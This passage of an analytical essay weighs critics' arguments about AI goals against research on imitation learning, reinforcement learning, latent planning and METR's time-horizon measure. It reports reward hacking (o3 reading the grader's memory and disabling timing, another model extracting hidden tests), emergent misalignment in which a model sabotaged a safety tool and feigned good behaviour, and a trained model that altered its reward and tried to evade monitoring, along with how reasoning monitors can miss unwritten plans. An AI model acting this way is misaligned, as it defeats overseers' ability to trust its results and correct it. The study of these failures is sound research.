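A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1,000-rated player plays like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated one in the same way. The moves in this model's training data were also less varied.

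The vote fails when the most common move is wrong. Suppose 40% of the players' moves in a position are right, but 45% take the same poisoned pawn. A model that always plays the most common move would always be wrong in that position, and would do better by copying the players' proportions. A vote also can't choose a move that nobody plays. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors by voting is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts.

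Some of the same researchers then looked for other ways a model could outperform the experts it learns from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up a fictional world and had simulated experts write about it. When the experts made unrelated errors, the vote among them was very effective, and a model trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right got over 80% right. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, their errors mattered less, because most of the text on any subject came from somebody who understood it. With enough such experts, the model was nearly perfect even if each one knew only 1% of the facts.

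Combining knowledge was harder. One expert might know who founded a company and another where she was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names and relations often occur together. When it could first write out the connecting fact, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues used small models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems. They also note that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

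These experiments show that imitation doesn't limit a model to the level of the best individual. A model that learned from many people could know more than any one of them and make fewer mistakes. The experiments don't refute Byrnes's claim, which is about the long run. He accepts that language models can go a small step beyond existing work, as human experts do. But people invented language, science and industry without anybody supplying the training data, and he doesn't think models that learn by imitation could do the same, even if a great many of them worked on it for centuries.

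### Could human norms survive further training?

A model that learns to solve problems by imitating people may also learn what they consider cheating, when they ask permission and when they stop. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that a language model might become a consequentialist through reinforcement learning and still have human-like goals, because it started from human behavior. Most people pursue goals without being ruthless.

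The reader asked Byrnes to imagine competent adults who can read and write but forget everything after an hour. With obsessive note-taking, they might eventually invent a great deal, and they would plan the whole time while still having ordinary social feelings. The reader asked why a model couldn't learn to imitate that. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he is after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the way he changes in between. He also thinks any system that keeps learning on its own would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on results, and that this would gradually dilute whatever it had learned from people. The reader wasn't very optimistic either, and expected developers to make such systems ruthless by accident unless they were very skillful or very lucky.

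Byrnes's answer may be right about systems that learn for centuries, but his account of current training supports the optimists more than he acknowledges. If reinforcement learning mostly favors some human patterns over others, then a model that becomes superhuman at proofs through such training is still using largely human methods. It would be odd if it kept those methods but lost every norm that came with them. The danger returns in full only if reinforcement learning does much more than Byrnes thinks it does today, which he expects to happen in any language model that reaches superintelligence.

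Losing the human patterns would have a drawback even if the new motives were harmless. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the less an AI's motives resemble people's own, the harder it is for people to predict how the AI will apply them in a new situation.

### How to find out where the skill came from

Researchers could give the same problems to a pretrained model and to the version that has gone through reinforcement learning, and let the pretrained model try each problem thousands of times. If the pretrained model succeeds 0.1% of the time, as in Byrnes's example, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one correct proof. Reinforcement learning would then have made an existing skill reliable. If the pretrained model never succeeds, the skill may be new, or the proof may be too long for the pretrained model to complete without an error. A model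 that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time will complete the whole proof only about once in 70,000 attempts, so researchers would also have to test the steps separately.

A different experiment would test whether human norms survive reinforcement learning. Developers could take one pretrained model, train copies of it with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks without exploitable bugs, and measure how often each copy cheats or deceives people when doing so would benefit it. Byrnes's exchange rate implies that cheating will rise with skill. If the training only refines inherited habits, cheating should stay about level.

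Imitation, reinforcement learning and search at run time probably all contributed to the superhuman mathematics of 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each one did. The uncredited ideas in two of OpenAI's August results suggest imitation, or at least recombination of what people had written. But a majority vote over existing text can't produce a proof that nobody has written, and the models that succeeded had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Search at run time presumably mattered most for the Navier–Stokes result, which used a swarm of agents.

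If imitation turns out to explain most of these models' success, then it can take a model further than the critics' argument allows, at least in mathematics. If reinforcement learning or search explains most of it, Byrnes and Yudkowsky were right about what it takes to go beyond people, and the safety of these models depends on how much of what they learned from imitating people survived the training. OpenAI could narrow this down by running the pretrained version of its model many times on the problems for which it has complete Lean proofs.

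## Do reasoning models plan in the way the critics predicted?

Reinforcement learning is the part of current training that most resembles what Yudkowsky warned about, because it selects a model's answers by their results. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described it as the major new stage of training and wrote that models trained this way develop "strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans."

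Critics like Yudkowsky and Byrnes would expect systems selected for results to search over outcomes and to keep going when something blocks them. They would also expect the skill to carry over to other fields and eventually to come with goals that outlast the task. Researchers can now check each of these predictions.

### How the training works

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One round of training goes like this:

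1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. DeepSeek also gave some credit for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation.
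4. It adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and score 1, and the other six are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows how these advantages change with the number of right answers.

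| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The same advantage applies to the whole answer. Because the checker scores only the final result, any lucky guesses or pointless detours in a correct answer also become more likely.

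DeepSeek first applied this method directly to a pretrained model, without showing it any worked solutions written by people. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score. The model's reasoning grew longer as training went on. It began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

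Byrnes argued that reinforcement learning leaves a model close to its pretrained state, partly because developers penalize it for drifting. DeepSeek used such a penalty, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model, from which drift was measured, with the latest version, so the model could drift a long way over 10,400 steps.

### Does the training add new abilities?

DeepSeek said the pretrained model had "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So the model may already have had the habit of checking its work, and later training may have made it do so more often.

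*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The further-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its further-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

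Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success on A to 90%, but the model no longer produces the rare line of thought that solved B. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

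Lucky guesses could explain some of the pretrained models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that a model could still solve. The pretrained model had solved 25 such problems in a grade-school set, and it had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model. Reinforcement learning taught it to solve 29 problems that the pretrained model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but the pretrained model could already solve all 29 within 64 varied attempts.

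There is also good evidence on the other side. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of artificial puzzles that a small model never solved in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. The stages were important because, when every attempt fails, the advantage formula gives the training nothing to strengthen. The same paper describes ProRL, in which much longer training helped a model with letter puzzles that the original model was bad at. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also trained a small model for a long time and reports a gain of 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% in mathematics, perhaps because the model had already practised mathematics a lot. Judging by its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports the same side.

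The two sets of results are compatible. Short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities reliable, while long or carefully staged training on unfamiliar ones can add new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found some of both effects, since another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%. All these models are far smaller than the ones that proved new theorems in 2026. Yue and colleagues also left open whether more training would change their result.

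A pretrained model that makes 128 attempts and keeps the one that passes a check is already searching, and reinforcement learning does much of that searching in advance. Both methods select by results, so the dispute matters less for the necessity claim than for Byrnes's question about where the skill comes from, and therefore for whether human norms survive the training.

### Planning that never reaches the page

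A model can also plan without writing the plan down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit." The researchers found activity inside the network that stood for "rabbit" before the model had written the second line, which suggests that it had a rhyme in place from the start rather than looking for one at the end. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "a powerful habit."

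Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word from a network's activity doesn't show that the network is planning. The output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict, but the program doesn't plan. They count a network as planning only if its internal representation of the future word causes that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between places in a network where the rhyme can only be read and places where changing it changes the output.

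Hanna and Ameisen applied their test to open models of five sizes. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is." A model that writes "an" next must already be preparing to write "accountant." Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing the activity for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an," and amplifying the same kind of activity helped the smaller models that had failed. The larger models also rhymed more than half of their couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the planned rhyme shaped the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence for both kinds of planning across 23 open models.

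All this is planning on the scale of Ngo's poet, who thinks only a few words ahead. The model plans only its own next line and doesn't have to predict how a reader will respond. Still, Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a reasoning model, so it learned to pick an ending and work toward it without long training on checkable problems. This fits Yudkowsky's point that a program that predicts the writing of people who plan will pick up some ability to plan.

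### Cheating on the test

The clearest match with the critics' predictions is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases, mostly involving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one case, o3's task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer the grader had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the step that let the grader measure the true running time. To do this, o3 had to work out how the grader would respond to its code, so it was searching over outcomes, including ones its users didn't want.

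The advantage formula explains how training could produce this. If two of eight programs pass the tests, and one of those two passes by tampering with the tests, both get an advantage of +1.73. Training then makes the tampering more likely along with the honest work. On a task that nobody can do honestly, it strengthens only the tampering.

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan like the one for the graphics chip matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research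 that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

This looks like the persistence that Soares described with his laser, in which an owner's instruction becomes one more obstacle. But METR points out that o3 received no reward during these tests, so its behavior was a habit carried over from training. The model may also have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. One reason to doubt the game explanation is that people also attempted the tasks and earned money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a comparable way.

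On the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Aren't AIs just tools?* presents cheating as evidence that training AI to be more effective also makes it "more driven." METR itself called the cheating it saw fairly benign, because the models described what they were doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that a typical exploit now takes more steps than it did then, and that the steps are more complex.

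Instructions seem to work better on some newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating on tasks that no model could complete honestly.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, told not to cheat | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | 45.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
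| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The more capable model cheated less and responded better to the instruction, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the critics' argument predicts. But one cheating attempt in five is still a lot for a model that has just received an instruction not to cheat. (Cheating also makes it harder to measure how long a task AI can complete.)

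### Does cheating spread?

The critics' third prediction was that what a model learns in one domain would transfer to others. Huan and colleagues found that training on mathematics improves programming, and cheating also seems to transfer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat under reinforcement learning also cheated in domains they had not trained on.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a more worrying result, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be well-behaved. When the researchers asked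 it to help write code for the safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehavior. After training on human ratings, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work.

The remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other ways. Strict warnings against cheating led to the most misbehavior. Anthropic says it now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, when it trains Claude.

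In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions would fail, and hinted at ways around the tests, such as making the program exit before any test ran. They then measured the model's behavior with an automated auditor and two invented office situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect its misbehavior. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain more influence. Only the models that learned to cheat behaved worse overall. With permission to cheat, the models behaved about as well as those that had never cheated.

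However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which permission made no measurable difference. The full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehavior behind "contextual triggers." The misbehavior that remained in Anthropic's programming tests looks like an example of this.

These studies support the critics' general worry that training for results can produce motives nobody chose, but they fit the critics' explanation less well. Permission to cheat would not affect a pure consequentialist that wanted a high score, since cheating earns the same score either way. Sabotaging a safety tool also earned the model nothing in training. A better explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things. Permission to cheat then removes the reason to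 act like that kind of person. If so, the wider misbehavior came mostly from imitation, which Byrnes considers the safer source of skill.

### A model that wanted the score

A later Anthropic experiment produced behavior closer to what the critics predicted. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a model the size of Claude Opus, called "Hacker-Opus", that researchers trained on 80 real training tasks known to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems without permission, altered its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

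Such tasks were not especially rare. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), a Japanese news report, says a review begun in April 2026 found cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of Anthropic's training environments. In February the company had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating. The model that became Hacker-Opus did not behave comparably before the extra training, and neither did the models Anthropic had released.

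But Hacker-Opus did not become bad in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet. It would do such things only when a prompt told it that its work would be graded and it could see a grader. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or that it cared about rewards beyond the episode (one attempt at one task).

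Astral Codex Ten discusses the writer Nostalgebraist's distinction between reflexes and goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without thinking first, such as writing clickbait phrases even after a user has asked it a hundred times to stop. An attack on a grader is goal-seeking, because it takes many steps and the model chooses each one to help with that particular test. Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use but goal-seeking doesn't. His evidence is mainly his own everyday work with two models that often cheat on tests, which he found annoying but never saw try anything like an elaborate deception. Astral Codex Ten finds this only very slightly reassuring, which seems about right. Ordinary use also gives a model fewer chances to gain anything by cheating.

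### Limits on the search

People who doubt the match with the critics' predictions can point to three ways in which today's models differ from the planner Yudkowsky described.

Their goals seem to end with the episode. Training scores nothing that happens afterwards, so it gives a model no direct reason to gather power for later, and Hacker-Opus apparently didn't try to. This is the best evidence against the fourth prediction, about goals that outlast the task. Yudkowsky could reply with his comparison to natural selection, which did not make people care only about offspring. There is also a more practical problem, which is that an agent's episode may now last for hours and include access to the internet. A model that cares only about the current score can do a lot of damage in that time, as the incidents of 2026 suggest. (Some researchers want to limit how far ahead training rewards a model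 for looking, to make this less likely.)

The prompt also sets the goal. The same model will prove a theorem for one user and fix a bug for the next, with no sign of a goal of its own. METR's results weaken this point, because o3 understood what the user wanted and pursued the score anyway. Hacker-Opus weakens it further. If one sentence about grading can turn a polite assistant into an attacker, then the prompt that lets a user set the goal can also make it go wrong. This is close to what the nearness claim predicts, although Hacker-Opus had gone through training designed to bring out its worst behavior.

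The last difference is that reasoning models write out most of their steps, so people can read a plan before it succeeds. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. Monitoring also worked better on more complex reasoning, the kind a dangerous plan would need. With OpenAI's help, METR tested a cheating detector on o3's private reasoning. The flagged passages discussed cheating openly, though tersely, often with whole sentences left out.

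Work from 2026 gives some reasons to rely less on models' written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen found that unwritten planning increases with a model's size, and they warn that it could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who reads its reasoning. MIRI cites a finding that the written reasoning includes an explicit justification in 72% of cheating episodes, but not in the rest. Jose and Stastny showed that a model's own account of its attitudes can also be misleading. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described cheating in those terms, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on their scale of misbehavior (0.37 to 0.55) than models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

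Developers also have reasons to train models in ways that make the written reasoning less informative, even if that isn't their aim. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and when DeepSeek rewarded a later version for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. A company that cared only about scores would have left the mixture alone. Penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is riskier still, because the training then favors whatever cheating the monitor misses. METR recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the tests and then fixing the tests. The unwritten planning researchers have measured so far covers only a few words, so a model carrying out a long plan probably still has to write much of it down.

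## Does success on longer tasks mean more autonomy?

In 2023, some people asked when those who had expected AIs to be agents would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed that not wanting things and being bad at long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact." If he is right, an AI that succeeds at longer tasks must also have acquired something like goals. The length of the tasks AI can do has grown very quickly since then, so his claim matters even for assistants that seem well behaved.

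### What Soares means by wanting

Soares says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this standard, a chess program wants checkmate because it gets there whatever its opponent plays.

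Long real-world tasks run into obstacles that nobody can plan for. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this almost a tautology, and adds that wanting comes in degrees.

He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that an AI's target need not be the one its developers trained for, just as natural selection didn't make people care only about offspring. An AI that is very good at getting past obstacles might be pursuing something nobody asked for, and its owners' attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

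A later review of the essay, apparently by Byrnes, describes two reactions to the observation that language models don't pursue long-term goals on their own. A person worried about AI is relieved, while an investor who wants an AI that can found and run a company complains. Companies are trying to build what the investor wants, and if they succeed, the worried person will no longer have this reason for relief.

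The reviewer didn't think this proved disaster was coming. An AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and it could choose integrity whenever the two conflicted, as many people do. Developers might also manage to build an AI whose goal never makes betrayal look attractive, or companies could keep people in the loop. Soares's essay discusses none of these possibilities.

### Does it matter who chooses the goal?

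Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. The test is how it responds to the same question about Y. Suppose a hospital asks an AI how to move its patient records to a new computer system by Sunday, and on Monday asks how to move them back. If the AI helps equally well both times, it is good at predicting the results of actions, and the hospital supplies the goal.

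Christiano thought Soares was relying on two meanings of "want." If an AI wants whatever it is currently working toward, then any AI that completes long tasks wants things by definition. The arguments about danger also require that people can't control what the AI wants or test for it. Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, especially reward or whatever had reliably accompanied reward in training, but he linked this to general competence rather than task length.

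A commenter closer to Soares's view replied that an AI which wants what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still want something. On this view, the first step is to agree that long tasks go together with wanting, and the next is to argue about whether people will be able to see and change what the AI wants. This is a fair defence of the essay's title, but it removes most of what made the title alarming, because the danger now depends entirely on the second step.

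Another commenter described how an AI might complete a long project without aiming at its outcome. Its developers would train it for six-month projects by having a person rate how promising each hour of work seemed. The AI would learn to produce an hour of work that a person approves of, and might never aim at anything beyond the next rating. The commenter acknowledged that this could work less well than training on final results, and that the argument would weaken if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

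In 2021, Ngo imagined a scientist who reasons brilliantly for a few days but loses track after a week. An AI like this would be another way to get useful work on hard problems without the danger. It would want things in Soares's sense, but only briefly, and a plan to take over the world presumably takes longer than a week. How much protection this offers depends on how quickly AIs become able to stay on track for longer.

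One commenter tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he thought it very likely that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Others pointed out that nobody had said how to measure whether an AI is tool-like, and nobody in the discussion found a way. Within two years, though, there was a measure of the length of tasks AI can do.

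### How METR measures the length of a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it like this:

1. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
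2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon works the same way.

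The curve gives the odds of success as (h/t)ᵇ, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In December 2025 METR published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours and 50 minutes in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. If the odds of success on a task of t minutes are (289/t)ᵇ, then 80% success, or odds of 4 to 1, at 27 minutes gives b ≈ 0.585. For a 16-hour task, the odds are (289/960)^0.585, or about 0.50 to 1, which is a 33% chance of success.

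The table gives other points on this curve. The last column shows what would happen if the agent instead had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work.

| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success if failures came at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
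| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

Success rates for Ngo's scientist would look more like the last column, or drop even more sharply after a certain point. Opus 4.5 failed at one in five half-hour tasks, yet its curve implies that it would finish more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a full working week. The bottom rows go well beyond what the old tasks could measure reliably, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. But the shallow curve suggests that the kind of task matters a great deal, as well as its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a supporting example. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

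### The trend and how far to trust it

On METR's revised set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least four doublings in little more than a year. METR gave no exact figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised set, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

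The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still bias the trend.

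The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

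On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure." The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

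### One model with three horizons

Cheating can change a horizon far more than any choice of statistical method. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests' contents. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

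| How METR treated cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

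This is some of the best evidence for the link Soares proposed, though it comes from a test that METR designed to measure ability. The model couldn't easily do a task as intended and found another way to get the score. The model's time horizon changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether METR counts this as resourcefulness or misconduct. The reviewer of Soares's essay had also paired an AI that finds unconventional solutions with one that games its tests. But the cheating may also be a habit from training, as it seemed to be with o3, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often it happens.

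### Human time and real work

A 16-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty. METR explicitly says it does not mean that an AI can work unsupervised for 16 hours. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

An agent's time horizon also doesn't measure how much freedom it has. One company might make an agent with a 16-hour horizon ask permission before every command, while another gives an agent with a 10-minute horizon the password to all its servers. The second agent has more autonomy and could easily do more damage.

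METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR times on these tasks don't know the project in advance. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes the tests.

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work show how large this difference can be. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but it started from a much lower level than METR's horizons would suggest. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

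In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's figures to argue that METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of real work. He adds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her workplace, Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

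More useful models don't necessarily work more independently, either. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of that speedup came from people using the models as research assistants while staying in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

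### Two agents with the same horizon

Naam questions how long a task AI can really do. Soares's inference would still have a problem even if METR's horizons matched real work exactly, because an agent can get better at long tasks without getting better at overcoming obstacles.

When METR (2025) introduced the measure, it said that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step, and it thought this was why task length was a helpful way to look at AI progress. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of ruining a 40-step task at each step. It finishes the task 0.98⁴⁰ of the time, or about 45%. If the chance falls to 0.5% per step, the agent can finish a 160-step task about as often, so its horizon has quadrupled.

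The share of steps with an unrepaired mistake can fall from 2% to 0.5% in at least two ways. A careful agent makes mistakes in only 0.5% of its steps but repairs none of them. A persistent agent still makes mistakes in 2% of its steps but notices and repairs three out of four. METR would measure the same horizon for both, but only the persistent agent has become more like the machine Soares describes, which keeps finding its way back to the target.

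METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent probably needs some persistence to do that. But a task can be hard to divide and still contain few surprises. Sumner's port of Bun was an enormous job, yet the old program showed at every point what the new one had to do.

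The persistence may also come from the scaffold, the software around the model. If the scaffold adds the line "Goal: move the records to the new system" to the text before every step, the agent will keep returning to that goal, and anyone who can edit the line can change the goal. Soares's definition covers this agent too, since he makes no claim about what happens inside it. This is also the kind of agent Christiano thought people could control.

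Success on longer tasks is weak evidence that an agent is more persistent, and much weaker evidence that it has goals people can't change. But if an agent has such goals, being able to work for longer makes them more dangerous, because an agent that can only manage an hour of work can't do much to stop people from switching it off.

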